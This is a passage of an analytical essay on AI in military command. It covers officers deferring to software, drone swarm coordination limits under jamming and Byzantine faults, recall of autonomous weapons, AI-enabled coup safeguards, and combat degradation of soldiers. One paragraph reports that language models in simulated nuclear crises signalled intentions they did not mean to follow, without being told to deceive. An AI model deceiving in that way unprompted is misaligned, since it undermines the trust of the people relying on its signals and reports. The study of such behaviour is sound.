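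The reasoning is that people and software make different mistakes, so each can catch some of the other's. *Strategic Centaurs*, written by three members of the US Army War College and published by the Modern War Institute, applies this to senior command. Software would search through data that no staff could read in time, while officers would consider how each operation served the purpose of the war and how the fighting might end.

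However, an officer working with the software doesn't always make fewer mistakes than the software alone. Suppose the software gets 10 decisions in 100 wrong. An officer who corrects six of them but wrongly overrules four good ones reduces the errors to eight. If the officer wrongly overrules eight good ones, the errors rise to 12, which is worse than the software alone. As the software improves, the officer has fewer mistakes to correct but just as many chances to introduce new ones.

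*Strategic Centaurs* concedes that a human adds nothing in chess when there are only 30 to 60 seconds for a move. It also accepts that machines may come to direct people in fast tactical fighting, and it argues for human control mainly in strategy. Chess programs have become much stronger since 2005, so the amateurs' victory is weak evidence about human-machine teams today. Hill and Gerras object that people in the loop would slow the software down and that disliking machine command doesn't make it impossible.

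Officers may also fail to make the corrections that justify their place in the team. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a war game at the Army War College on 18 July 2025. One team used Donovan, a system running OpenAI's GPT-4o, and asked it for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked sound but ignored resource limits. When the players discovered this half an hour into the game, one said, "The machine said it was okay." They nearly lost the game because of the delay.

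Wilcox and Metcalf, who both teach at the college and helped to write *Strategic Centaurs*, call their evidence anecdotal. It comes from one team using a model that is now well out of date. It also counts against the team's poor training at least as much as against the software, because the players could have checked the plan but didn't.

### How commanders lose their skill

Such lapses could become more common as officers get used to AI. In November 2026, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argued that relying on software weakens what the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz called *coup d'œil*, the ability to see quickly what matters in a confused situation. Officers develop this ability by making decisions themselves. If they mostly accept the software's recommendations, they get less practice and become worse at spotting bad ones, which gives them more reason to defer next time.

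Brittain-Hale and Soldaat cite research in which people in high-stakes work accepted automated recommendations 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even when the recommendations were demonstrably wrong. An officer who accepted 70 per cent of wrong recommendations would catch only three of the ten mistakes in the example above. They also cite a 2024 review which found that people using AI can outperform people without it if they actively check its output. That supports giving officers software, but the case for keeping the officers also requires evidence that the team outperforms the AI alone.

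Defence Connect's *From aye, aye to AI* describes a similar loss in how officers use doctrine, the army's written guidance on how to fight. Officers come to understand a particular case by working out how doctrine applies to it. A language model that returns a yes or no removes that work, so the officer may approve a decision without understanding it.

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat want military academies to make officers write out their reasoning, challenge one another's conclusions and practise working without the software. These remedies seem sensible, but they take time, and saving time is one of the main reasons for using AI.

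The loss of skill is mainly an argument against mixed command. A force that software directs by itself doesn't need an officer with *coup d'œil* to check each order. If reliance on AI makes officers worse at command, that strengthens the case for machine command, because the human alternative is weaker. The lost skill would still matter if the software failed and officers who hadn't commanded for years had to take over. Governments would also need people who knew enough about war to tell whether the software was serving their aims.

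Another of their worries, "delegated infopolitik", applies more directly to machine command. The term refers to political choices that developers build into software where commanders can't see them. In the farm example, a contractor's engineer might set the value of *c* without any minister or general discussing it. An officer who reviews each strike might notice that the setting puts civilians at too much risk. If nobody reviews the strikes, the error could persist until the deaths become public.

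### What newer models change

Supporters of AI command can reply that much of this argument describes older, narrower systems. Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote in 2020 about machine learning as a tool for prediction. Johnson discussed "narrow" AI, and in 2023 Lindsay called artificial general intelligence "still just science fiction". Current models can take a written aim, weigh it against other aims and work on problems that nobody prepared them for. The comparison with bread and butter no longer holds if the same software supplies both prediction and a form of judgement. If that judgement is good enough, people's judgement could lose value too.

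*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) gives some evidence for this reply. In simulated nuclear crises, leading models predicted their opponents' moves, reasoned about their thinking and adapted with experience. They also signalled intentions they didn't mean to follow, although nobody had told them to deceive. But their judgement was uneven. Claude Sonnet 4 was patient when a game had no fixed end but vulnerable to nuclear gambles when there was a deadline.

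AI may also be able to follow a commander's intent without detailed instructions. In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026) argues that officers should treat AI agents as subordinates who act within that intent even when they lose contact with their commander, while a human commander is accountable for the risk. Nichols, a US Air Force cyber officer, runs dozens of agents at home that look for underpriced computer hardware. He admits that this doesn't carry over to combat, and he would not yet let agents use lethal force.

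Nichols also cites tests by the evaluation group METR. In 2023, models had about an even chance of completing tasks that took human experts four minutes. By August 2026, that task length had passed 16 hours, the longest that METR could measure reliably. One model, however, completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice at a task that takes a person ten seconds. A commander therefore can't assume that software able to handle a difficult operation will also get the simple parts right.

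Wilcox and Metcalf argue that generative AI, by design, can't reason about events without precedent. Their example is an exercise on 1 July 2025 in which Army strategists planned a response to a Chinese cyber-attack. The AI didn't suggest that Taiwan might be relevant, and the lead facilitator noticed the omission. But the students had missed Taiwan too, and a crisis over Taiwan has precedents. The exercise shows that one older model failed to widen a discussion, but it doesn't prove that no model could.

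The strongest part of the argument about judgement is that people must set the war's aims. An AI could tell a government how many soldiers it would probably lose in recapturing a province, and might argue well for or against the attempt. Greater intelligence wouldn't give it the right to decide what the province was worth to the country. But people also set the aims of the AI-run army that Lacey imagines, so this argument leaves a good deal of room for machine command.

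Lindsay's point that an enemy will look for problems the software hasn't met also holds, whatever model the army uses. Experiments are now needed to show whether officers would handle those problems better, and whether they would correct more mistakes than they make themselves. Researchers could give the same battles to officers, to software and to teams of both.

Judgement about changing stakes is harder to test, because there may be no agreed right answer. Researchers could give officers and software the same written aims and the same situation, then announce halfway through that peace talks had begun. The political leaders who wrote the aims could compare the decisions without knowing who had made them. If they preferred the software's decisions as often as the officers', it would be hard to argue that only people have the judgement a commander needs.

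## Distributed control and what it can guarantee when links fail

A force can be paralysed if its orders never arrive, however good the judgement behind them. Supporters of distributed control expect it to protect a machine force from this, since no single loss can stop drones that agree among themselves on what to do. But computer scientists have proved limits on what any group can agree on when messages may not arrive, and these limits partly determine how well distributed control can work.

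### The case for swarms

The modern argument comes from *Swarming and the Future of Conflict* (Arquilla and Ronfeldt, 2000), published by RAND, an American research organisation. It sorts ways of fighting into melee, massing, manoeuvre and swarming. An army that swarms strikes from all directions at once and can come together to do so repeatedly. The report's examples include Mongol cavalry, the English ships that harried the Spanish Armada in 1588 and the German U-boat packs of the Second World War. Arquilla and Ronfeldt wanted the US military to form small, dispersed, networked units and abolish many of its formations above the company.

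Arquilla and Ronfeldt thought that a melee needs the least information and that swarming depends completely on fast and robust communications. This dependence endangered the U-boat packs, because a headquarters on land directed them by radio and the Allies used the radio traffic to find them. The packs count as swarms under the RAND definition, even though their control was centralised.

Bates and Quick (2025), in *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet — But They Could*, also treat swarming as the stage after manoeuvre, but they hold that a real swarm must have distributed control. They imagine a battle between two forces of 500 drones. One operator controls the Blue force, which flies in scripted formations, and each Blue drone attacks an enemy near it. The Red drones share what they see over short-range radio links and assign one drone to each target, even after jamming cuts them off from their headquarters.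 Red adapts to unexpected events as a group, whereas Blue depends on its single operator.

Bates runs Cachai, a startup that licenses software of the kind the article urges the Pentagon to buy. The battle is also a thought experiment, so its result follows from its setup. Blue's drones choose their own targets, so killing the operator wouldn't stop them from fighting, but they would waste shots by aiming at the same targets. If each of Blue's 500 drones picked a Red drone at random, they would aim at about 316 different ones, while Red's would aim at all 500 of Blue's. Red's large advantage comes from sharing out targets well.

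Red also needs its own links to survive, and keeping its drones close together can help. In open air, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. If two drones are 50 metres apart and the jammer is five kilometres away, the jammer has to transmit about 10,000 times as much power as a drone does to match its signal. If the drone transmits a tenth of a watt, the jammer needs a kilowatt. If the drones spread out to 500 metres apart, the jammer needs only ten watts. An enemy could also fly a small jammer in among them.

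### What armies and companies have built

Bates and Quick wrote in August 2025 that they had seen no evidence of true drone swarming anywhere. Robert Tollast was similarly skeptical of current technology in RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* (July 2026), and thinks "single operator, multi-platform" is a better name for what armies now call swarms. Armies have shown such systems in live-fire trials but haven't used them on any meaningful scale in Ukraine, which fits Colonel Pavlenko's view that swarming software is not yet combat proven.

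Bates and Quick conclude from this that armies should stop settling for one operator with many drones, but Tollast concludes that waiting for collectively intelligent swarms would mean missing gains already within reach. A 2007 study predicted that one person could reliably control no more than five vehicles, even perfectly autonomous ones, and the number today is about 100. It is also fairly easy to have drones in a salvo change course or turn back by themselves when they meet jamming.

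The claim that nobody swarms has at least one small exception. The Wall Street Journal has reported that Ukrainian units use software from Swarmer, an American startup, to let small groups of drones decide among themselves which attacks first and when. A person chooses the target. One officer said his unit had used the software more than 100 times. Control over the timing and order of the attack is distributed, but the groups are far smaller than 500.

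Builders of large civilian fleets have mostly chosen central control. Vásárhelyi (2026), in *Drone Swarms*, describes how his research team in Hungary flew 50 to 100 drones outdoors under distributed control and simulated up to 5,000. The team founded a company in 2015 because it believed such swarms were the future, but the company attracted few customers. It moved into drone shows, where a ground station sets every drone's path, and central control can now handle several thousand drones at once.

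He gives several reasons for the preference. A drone that only follows orders costs less because it needs less computing power and fewer sensors. Engineers can test and certify a fleet more easily if they know in advance where each drone will be. Vásárhelyi has also found that enlarging a distributed fleet is one of the hardest problems, because many drones reacting to one another can behave chaotically, although in theory it should be easy because no central computer becomes overloaded.

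Vásárhelyi heads the drone-show company, so his commercial interest runs opposite to Bates's. His evidence is also limited because it comes from civilian shows, where nobody attacks the ground station. Civilian customers have little reason to pay for a fleet that can survive the loss of its controller, but an army may have a very good reason to.

### Why messages can't make a joint attack certain

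The best-known limit on distributed control is the two generals problem, which the computer scientist Jim Gray formalised in 1978. Two divisions of an army are camped on separate hills above a valley held by the enemy. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may catch any messenger who crosses the valley.

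Suppose General A sends a message proposing an attack at dawn. A won't attack without knowing that the message arrived, so General B sends back a confirmation. B doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived, so B can't be sure that A will attack. A could confirm the confirmation, but would then have the same doubt about B.

Sending more messages doesn't help. If any scheme worked, there would be one that needed the fewest messages to get through. In that scheme, whoever sends the last message never learns whether it arrived, so that general has to attack either way. The other general must then attack either way too, or one would sometimes attack alone. The scheme would therefore work without the last message, which contradicts the assumption that it already needed the fewest.

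Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, explain the result in terms of common knowledge. A plan is common knowledge if both generals know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. They prove that a group can't gain common knowledge over links that may fail. *Common knowledge revisited* states that, as a consequence, neither general ever attacks under any scheme that prevents either from attacking alone.

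The proof assumes that neither general attacks if no messages get through. If they had agreed before parting to attack at dawn on Tuesday whatever happened, they would need no messengers. The theorem therefore doesn't restrict plans made before launch, but it does restrict joint decisions made afterwards in response to something only some of the units have seen. Bates and Quick want swarms for these later decisions.

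Random choice can make a split unlikely, though. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) studies a method devised earlier by Varghese and Lynch. The generals exchange messages for a fixed number of rounds, *R*. One general secretly picks a random number from 1 to *R* and includes it in the messages. Each general keeps a count that rises as confirmations, and confirmations of confirmations, arrive. At the end, a general attacks only if their own count has reached the secret number.

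Lost messages can leave one general's count a step behind the other's. The two then split only if the secret number falls on that step. With *R* rounds, an enemy who can't read the messages therefore has at most a 1 in *R* chance of causing a split, which is 10 per cent for ten rounds and 0.1 per cent for a thousand. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove that no method can do better.

Drones could exchange a thousand short messages in seconds, so a swarm with encrypted links is unlikely to attack with only part of its force by accident. But the method does nothing to make an attack happen. An enemy who blocks every message will almost always keep both generals in camp, and preventing the attack may be the enemy's only goal.

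Real swarms often need less than perfect agreement. Halpern and Moses describe weaker kinds of coordination that practical systems can often achieve, such as acting within a fixed time of one another. According to Vásárhelyi, drones under distributed control often broadcast without confirming each message, because this is faster, and each drone has to work out for itself whether the others heard.

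The same theorem applies to two human colonels with unreliable radios, so none of this favours people over machines. Copies of one program have a small advantage because each can predict exactly what another would do with given information, but that helps only if the other's information is known.

### Silent units and lying units

A group of more than two units can often agree even when some have stopped responding, usually by majority vote. Suppose 100 drones have to choose between attacking a bridge and attacking a fuel depot, and 51 must accept a proposal before any drone acts on it. Any two groups of 51 share at least two drones, so if no drone accepts both proposals, the swarm can't commit to both.

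A group of 2*f* + 1 units can lose any *f* of them and still have a majority. A swarm of 99 drones can therefore still reach a majority vote when 49 are silent, whether the enemy has destroyed them or only jammed them.

The surviving drones can't tell whether missing ones have been destroyed or only cut off, which becomes a problem as losses mount. If 60 of the 100 drones are destroyed, the remaining 40 can never reach the 51 votes needed for a majority. The swarm can avoid this by voting to remove lost drones from its membership while it still has a majority. When 60 remain, they can agree to count themselves as a swarm of 60, in which 31 votes are enough. But if the enemy destroys 60 at once, the other 40 don't have enough votes to change the membership. They can't safely declare themselves the whole swarm, because the missing 60 might still be flying and voting.

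Agreement is harder if some units send false messages, perhaps because they are faulty or the enemy has taken them over. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) works out how many such units a group can contain and still agree. The US Army and its missile defence command helped fund the research, and one of the paper's examples is a missile defence system with several computing sites.

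Suppose a commander tells a loyal lieutenant to attack, but a second lieutenant reports that the commander said to retreat. Either the second lieutenant is lying, or the commander is a traitor who gave them different orders. The first lieutenant receives the same messages in both cases, and so has no safe way to respond. With a third lieutenant, the three can compare what they heard and follow the majority.

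Lamport and colleagues prove that a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to tolerate *f* members that send false information, so a swarm of 100 drones can tolerate 33. With their method, the swarm would send 9,801 messages to pass on one order safely if one drone might send false information, and about 951,000 if two might. Later methods need far fewer messages, but every extra message gives a jammer another chance to interfere.

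Digital signatures change the result. If nobody can forge or alter a signed order, the lying lieutenant can't invent a "retreat" from the commander, and the lieutenants can catch a commander who signs two different orders by comparing what they received. The loyal units can then agree no matter how many liars there are, as long as they can still reach one another without going through a liar.

Signatures prove who sent a message, but not that it is true. If the enemy captures a drone with its signing key intact, they can use the key to sign a report that a school is a barracks, and the loyal drones will all agree on that false report. Lamport and colleagues make this point about faulty sensors, and recommend using several sources for any important input. Voting will not help if the same flaw has corrupted every drone.

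Their main results also assume that messages between loyal units arrive. An enemy who can both jam some links and corrupt some drones is therefore more dangerous than we would expect from the one-in-three limit on corrupted drones.

### A hundred drones and a hundred targets

When broken links split a force into groups that can't reach one another, called a partition, each group must either wait until it can agree with the rest or act on what it knows. Waiting lets the enemy stop a group by cutting a link, but if the groups act, they may do contradictory things. No software can avoid this choice, which database designers know from the CAP theorem. For example, a bank that loses contact with a branch can refuse withdrawals there, or allow them and risk paying out the same money twice.

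Suppose 100 drones are attacking 100 targets, and one drone is enough for each. If all the drones can communicate, they assign themselves one target each and cover all 100.

If 100 drones can't communicate at all, and each picks one of 100 targets at random, some targets get several drones and others get none. Each drone has a 99 per cent chance of not picking a given target, so the chance that no drone picks it is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. The drones therefore cover about 63 targets on average.

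Now suppose jamming splits them into groups of 60 and 40. Each group coordinates internally but doesn't know what the other is doing. The larger group covers 60 targets. Each target the smaller group picks has a 40 per cent chance of being one the larger group didn't cover, so the 40 drones add about 16 targets, for a total of about 76.

| State of the force | Targets covered on average |
|---|---|
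| All 100 drones coordinate | 100 |
| Groups of 60 and 40 both act | 76 |
| Four groups of 25 all act | 68 |
| Every drone chooses alone at random | 63 |
| Group of 60 acts, group of 40 waits | 60 |
| Controller lost before assigning targets, drones wait | 0 |

Most of the loss comes from the first split, which divides the swarm in two and reduces the total by 24 targets. Breaking those two groups into 100 separate drones reduces it by only another 13, so an enemy who has split a swarm once gains much less by jamming it further. Even when every drone is isolated, the swarm keeps nearly two-thirds of its effect, which is the best argument for distributed control.

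Acting beats waiting here, by 76 targets to 60, because a duplicated attack wastes only a drone. Waiting would be better if duplication did real harm. For example, if the groups had to destroy one of two bridges and save the other for their own army's advance, groups acting separately might each destroy a different one, leaving the army with neither.

The zero in the last row makes centralised control look worse than it has to be. If the controller assigns the targets before the enemy destroys it, the drones can still cover all 100. If it doesn't, drones with instructions to choose their own targets after losing contact would cover 63. If the controller has an even chance of assigning the targets in time, a force with this fallback covers about 82 on average, compared with 50 without it. The split swarm covers fewer than 82, but this comparison puts the swarm at a disadvantage by assuming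 that the enemy always manages to split it.

The drones can do better with a rule set before launch, such as drone 17 taking target 17. Both halves of a split swarm would then cover their own targets without communicating, and the total would be 100 again. Human armies do something similar when they give each company its own objective. The rule fails if the targets move, or if the drones discover them only after losing contact.

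It also wastes drones if the enemy shoots many down. Suppose 100 drones are attacking 50 targets, with two assigned to each, and half the drones are shot down on the way. By chance, some targets will have both of their assigned drones shot down, so the survivors cover only about 38 targets. If the 50 survivors can communicate, they can reassign themselves and cover all 50.

This supports the hybrid Vásárhelyi recommends, in which designers keep central control where they can and distribute decisions only where this brings a clear benefit. In a military version, a controller could plan the attack while the links last, and each drone could carry its own assignment in case the links fail. Drones still in contact with one another could then divide up the targets assigned to drones the enemy had destroyed.

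### How many losses a swarm can take

Most evidence about how swarms cope with losing members comes from simulation. According to one comparison, a swarm can lose up to 30 per cent of its drones and stay effective under distributed control, but only 5 per cent under centralised control, though these figures don't measure the same thing.

The 30 per cent comes mainly from a simulation of 50 robots sharing out tasks. The experimenters disabled 30 per cent of the robots partway through, and the rest stayed coordinated. Because the experimenters chose that level of loss, it isn't the most the robots could have survived. The 5 per cent appears to rest on a description of drone light shows, in which each drone follows a preset path and the others don't fill the gap if one fails. The comparison doesn't test a centrally controlled force under the same losses. A working central controller could also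 reassign the remaining drones, and would have more complete information for doing so.

Software that cooperates well in good conditions may do badly when something goes wrong. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines teams of programs that learn by trial, error and reward. Engineers usually tune such teams in ideal simulations to get the best cooperation, but the resulting teams are often not robust to real-world uncertainty, presumably because each member has come to rely on the others doing their part.

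Training a team on failures can help it recover from them. *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* describes a method called MARTA, in which one program learns when and where a failure would do most harm, another acts out the faulty behaviour, and the team learns to recover. This reduced failures in simulated traffic, robot teamwork, pursuit and battles in the computer game StarCraft, where the team's performance more than doubled in the best case. The approach is well suited to war because an enemy also looks for the most damaging failure, but the team learns to handle only the kinds of failure included in its training.

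A damaged robot can be worse for a swarm than a destroyed one. In experiments with simple ground robots that try to stay close together, a robot whose wheels have failed but whose signals still work can hold its neighbours back, because they keep close to it. An enemy might learn to cripple a few drones in this way instead of shooting down many. Roboticists have suggested that a swarm should learn to recognise and isolate such members, much as an immune system does. But the swarm would then also lose any working drone it wrongly identified as faulty.

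### What distribution costs

A force under distributed control gives the enemy more to capture. Each drone has to carry the software that chooses targets, the keys for communicating with the others and some information about the battle, whereas a centrally controlled drone can carry much less. If each of 100 drones lost over enemy territory has a 1 per cent chance of landing intact, the enemy has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one. Unencrypted maps and a target list were recovered from the Molniya that exploded in Zaporizhzhia.

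The drones also cost more. If the extra computing and sensors raise the price by a quarter, an army can buy 80 of these drones for the price of 100 simple ones. Even with perfect links, the 80 cover only 80 targets. The simple drones would do better on average if their controller had more than an 80 per cent chance of surviving long enough to assign the targets. Distributed control is therefore worth most to an army that expects to lose its headquarters or its links early.

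Units that can't communicate also find it harder to concentrate an attack. Suppose a ship can shoot down 50 drones before it has to reload. If 100 drones arrive together, 50 get through. If they arrive in groups of 60 and 40, half an hour apart, and the ship reloads in between, only ten get through, all from the larger group. Coordination also matters when targets need several hits. If 20 bunkers each take five hits to destroy, 100 coordinated drones can destroy them all, but drones that choose targets at random will destroy only about 11.

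Calling off an attack may be the most serious problem. A government that agrees to a ceasefire can't be certain that the order has reached every drone, and it can't wait for confirmations that may never come. Engineers could build the drones to continue until they receive an order to stop, but then jamming or a broken link can prevent the recall. They could instead build the drones to stop unless they keep receiving permission, but then the enemy can halt the attack by jamming. Small attack drones run out of power fairly quickly, which limits the danger, but the danger would be much greater with an armed boat or a mine that can wait for weeks.

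The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, considers leaderless swarms the most resistant to electromagnetic attack, but warns that they allow less human control. It adds that nobody can fully verify in advance how a swarm will behave as a group. This uncertainty is a legal problem, because states have a duty to review new weapons. It could also help an enemy, who may discover by experiment a reaction that the designers never saw.

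### Dividing authority among people

A force whose computing is spread across many machines can still be under one person's command. If a general ordered 10,000 drones to surround a parliament, the threat to its members would be the same whether the drones worked out the details among themselves or a central computer directed them.

People who seize power by force have usually needed many soldiers to go along with them, and machines that obey orders would remove that obstacle. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, discusses this danger and proposes, among other safeguards, that no single person should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup and that governments should buy such systems from several suppliers.

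The two kinds of distribution protect against different attacks. If five officials share control of one central computer, none of them can seize the force alone, but a missile can still destroy the computer. If one general controls a swarm, no single missile will stop the drones, but an enemy who steals the general's credentials takes control of all of them.

Dividing authority can make a force either harder or easier to paralyse, depending on how many officials must approve an attack. If a major attack needs approval from any three of five officials, an enemy has to corrupt or impersonate three of them to misuse the force. Killing or cutting off three would paralyse it, because the remaining two can't approve anything. Requiring four approvals makes misuse harder, but losing two officials is then enough to paralyse the force. If only two approvals are required, the enemy has to remove four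 officials to paralyse the force, but can misuse it by corrupting two.

A government could also divide the force equally among five commanders. An enemy who corrupted one commander would gain only a fifth of the drones, and if one commander were killed, the other four could fight on. But an attack that needed the whole force would require the commanders to agree, and with unreliable links they could not be certain of attacking together, as in the two generals problem. Buying from several suppliers would make it less likely that one flaw disabled the whole force, though drones from different makers might not work together as well.

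The rule for stopping an attack can differ from the rule for starting one. A government worried about coups or accidents might require three officials to launch the drones but let any one of them recall the drones. An enemy who corrupted or impersonated a single official could then halt every attack.

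## How much fear, fatigue and error cost human forces

Supporters of machine forces expect them to have an advantage because machines never freeze, flee or tire. The size of that advantage depends on how much fear and fatigue reduce human soldiers' fighting power. Armies and historians have tried to measure this since the Second World War, though their best-known figure is one of the least reliable.

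### How many soldiers fire

S. L. A. Marshall, a journalist who became the US Army's chief historian in Europe, wrote in *Men Against Fire* (1947) that no more than a quarter of American infantrymen in a battle fired their weapons at the enemy, and that the average was about 15 per cent. He blamed fear, and an upbringing that teaches people not to kill. If he was right, a robot that always fired would do the work of four to seven riflemen.

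Marshall said he had learned this by interviewing whole companies together soon after they had fought. Spiller (1988), in *S. L. A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire*, disputed his evidence and his hints that he had commanded infantry in combat. An American Heritage article (1989) recounts Spiller's investigation with Harold Leinbaugh, a former company commander. Marshall variously gave the number of companies as about 400, 603 and "something over 500". He said each company took two to four days, so interviewing even 400 would have kept him busy until late 1946, around when he was writing the book. His assistant, who attended most of the interviews, couldn't remember him ever asking who had fired, and his surviving notebooks contain no counts. Spiller concluded that the systematic collection of data "appears to have been an invention".

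In the battle that Marshall studied most closely, on the Pacific island of Makin in 1943, the problem was too much firing rather than too little. An engineer ran along the shore shouting that there were 150 Japanese soldiers in the trees. He had seen nobody, but American troops fired at trees and bushes and ignored orders to stop. The army's account, based on Marshall's own manuscript, includes a complaint about "trigger-happy" men. Leinbaugh adds that soldiers often have a good reason to hold their fire, because shooting reveals their position to the enemy. A robot that fired at every opportunity would reveal its position too.

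Chambers (2003), in *S. L. A. Marshall's Men Against Fire*, interviewed an officer who had escorted Marshall to the front in Korea in 1953. The officer remembered that Marshall asked about firing, but only in passing, and took few notes. Chambers thinks Marshall's figure was probably a guess. Engen (2011), in *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire*, looked at Canadian soldiers and found it premature to apply Marshall's claim to other armies.

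Marshall still has defenders. Trevor Dupuy, an American analyst who built mathematical models of combat from historical records, knew him and thought his observations were generally sound. A New Zealand study found that most soldiers had fired their weapons, but Dupuy questioned how many would admit after a war that they hadn't. He believed Marshall mainly because of a British study with much better evidence.

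### Shooting in trials and in battle

In the 1970s British forces began holding exercises with weapons that fired pulses of laser light instead of bullets, so that analysts could record who had hit whom. Soldiers moved, hid and shot much as they would in war, but without the danger of being shot. David Rowland, an analyst at the Ministry of Defence, noticed that defenders' rifle fire stopped almost every attack in the exercises, whereas real attacks had usually succeeded.

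Rowland therefore compared the exercises with more than 100 small battles from the Boer War and the two world wars. Dupuy (1990) reports in *Military History and Validation of Combat Models* that soldiers under real fire performed seven to ten times worse than soldiers in the exercises. A platoon that hit 70 attackers in an exercise would hit only seven to ten in battle. Rowland also measured the effects of suppression, surprise and shock, according to *David Rowland's The Stress of Battle* (2019), the History of Wargaming Project's summary of his later book on the research.

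Dupuy is inconsistent about which baseline Rowland used. Elsewhere, Dupuy describes a sevenfold to tenfold loss relative to the weapons' theoretical performance. Soldiers in exercises already fall well short of that performance, so if that was the baseline, danger itself would account for only part of this loss.

In *Small Arms, Small Data*, Salt (2016) gathered 83 measurements of shooting accuracy from 19 sources, including 22 measurements from combat. They support Rowland's finding that soldiers shoot far worse in battle than on the range. In some close-range ambushes, soldiers needed more than 200 rifle rounds for one hit. Salt also found that within about 100 metres, aim gets worse as the enemy gets closer, so the chance of a hit rises less than geometry would predict.

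Machines without fear would not necessarily remove the whole difference. According to Dupuy, Rowland didn't try to explain why soldiers did worse. Salt points out that much of the shooting in the jungle is aimed at places where the enemy might be. If a soldier's guess about the target's position is off by up to three metres either way, the misses look much like those in the combat records. A robot that couldn't see through leaves would miss for the same reason. But American police officers, who aren't shooting in jungle, also shoot less accurately at close range, and Salt tentatively concludes that hurried shooting under stress explains most of the decline in accuracy near the enemy.

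Machines may also do worse in battle than in trials, as the Lancet drone did when it swerved into a pile of debris. Nobody has run Rowland's comparison for machines. Comparing frightened soldiers with real robots would be fairer than comparing them with perfect ones.

Rowland's comparison mostly concerns fighting in open country. *The effect of combat degradation on the urban battle* (1991) extends it to towns, where the analysis also had to allow for surrender and soldiers' combat experience. Unlike bad shooting, surrender removes a soldier from the fight even though the enemy hasn't hit him.

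### What lost sleep does

Fatigue builds up over days. Dupuy's rule of thumb, based on battles of the Second World War, was that a division loses 5 percentage points of its effectiveness for each day in combat, until it reaches half its normal level after ten days. It regains 10 points for each day out of the fighting, so it would then need five days to recover. The rule combines the effects of fatigue with those of casualties.

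Experiments can separate the two. *The effect of sleep restriction on cognitive performance in elite cognitive performers* reviews such experiments, including a 2019 test of 15 serving soldiers by Smith and colleagues. After a night with only two hours for sleep, the soldiers made more mistakes telling friends from foes. After a second such night, they also spotted fewer of the most valuable targets. They still hit enemy targets about as accurately as before.

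Mental tiredness seems to have a similar effect even without lost sleep. In *Prior Mental Fatigue Impairs Marksmanship Decision Performance*, 20 infantrymen took part in a live-fire experiment. Those who were mentally tired made worse decisions about whether to shoot, but their accuracy did not decline.

Tired people may also become too ready to fire. *Experimental sleep loss, racial bias, and the decision criterion to shoot* describes a computer task in which participants decided whether to shoot people who might be armed. Sleep-deprived participants distinguished armed from unarmed targets about as well as rested participants did, but were more inclined to shoot in general.

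Lost sleep did not worsen performance in every group tested. *Caffeine improves reaction time, vigilance and logical reasoning* cites earlier tests in which lost sleep made ordinary soldiers less accurate but had no effect on special forces. Caffeine prevented the decline in the ordinary soldiers. In another study in the sleep review, 24 naval aviation trainees improved at a memory task over four nights with only four hours for sleep, perhaps because of practice.

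These experiments were small and exposed no one to enemy fire, but they suggest that fatigue harms decisions more than aim. A remotely controlled robot keeps the gun steady but still relies on a person who may be exhausted to make the decisions. Only software that makes the decisions itself would remove this weakness, and it also makes mistakes.

### What the loss is worth in numbers

A side whose soldiers fight badly can make up for it with more soldiers. During the First World War the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how many it would need.

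Suppose *A* soldiers fight *B* robots. Each soldier destroys *a* robots an hour, and each robot hits *b* soldiers an hour. The human side then loses *bB* soldiers an hour, and the machine side loses *aA* robots. The sides are evenly matched if they lose the same fraction of their strength each hour, which means that *bB*/*A* = *aA*/*B*. Multiplying both sides by *AB* gives:

*aA*² = *bB*²

Under Lanchester's square law, a force's strength is its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers. Numbers are squared because an extra soldier both adds fire and gives the enemy one more target.

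Suppose that soldiers and robots would be equally effective, except that fear and fatigue cut the soldiers' fire to a third. Then *a* is a third of *b*, so *A*² must be three times *B*² for the two sides to break even. The human side therefore needs √3 times as many fighters, or about 1,732 soldiers against 1,000 robots. If only 1,000 soldiers fought, the robots would destroy them all and have about 816 left.

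The result also implies that an army that considered only money, and not lives, could do better by spending it on soldiers if each fearless robot cost more than about 1.7 times as much as fielding a soldier.

But soldiers don't usually fight until all of them are dead. If the human side gives up after losing 30 per cent of its soldiers, while the robots fight until all of them are destroyed, the humans need 1,400 soldiers to beat 1,000 robots, even if fear doesn't affect their shooting. If fear also cuts their fire to a third, they need about 2,425.

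| What happens to the human side | Soldiers needed against 1,000 robots |
|---|---|
| Fire is normal, but it gives up after 30 per cent losses | 1,400 |
| Fire falls to a third, and it fights to the end | 1,732 |
| Fire falls to a third, and it gives up after 30 per cent losses | 2,425 |
| Fire falls to a seventh, and it fights to the end | 2,646 |

The last row is based on the low end of Rowland's range and on the assumption that robots would avoid all of that loss, though they would almost certainly avoid less.

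Lanchester's calculation holds only if every fighter can shoot at any enemy and switch to a new target as soon as the old one falls. Effectiveness must also stay constant, and neither side can receive reinforcements, hide or retreat. Real battles rarely meet these conditions. If fighters can't see individual targets and fire into an area, the rate of hits also depends on how many targets are in that area. Lanchester's linear law applies instead, and a side with a third of the effectiveness needs three times the numbers to match its opponent. Much of the shooting in Salt's data was of this kind.

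Historical tests give the square law mixed support. According to a review published by the Dupuy Institute, the law fitted American casualties reasonably well in one of the first tests, on the 1945 battle of Iwo Jima, but some later studies were less favourable. The calculation is useful for showing how a loss of effectiveness translates into numbers, but not for predicting who would win a particular battle.

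### Machines without fear in Ukraine

In April 2026 President Zelenskyy announced that Ukraine had, for the first time in the war, taken an enemy position using only ground robots and drones. Newsmax noted that nobody could independently verify the claim. Deccan Herald's *Killer robots* places the attack in the Kharkiv region in summer 2025. In July 2025, *Ground robots of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade force Russian troops to surrender* (Hubina, 2025) reported what appears to be the same attack.

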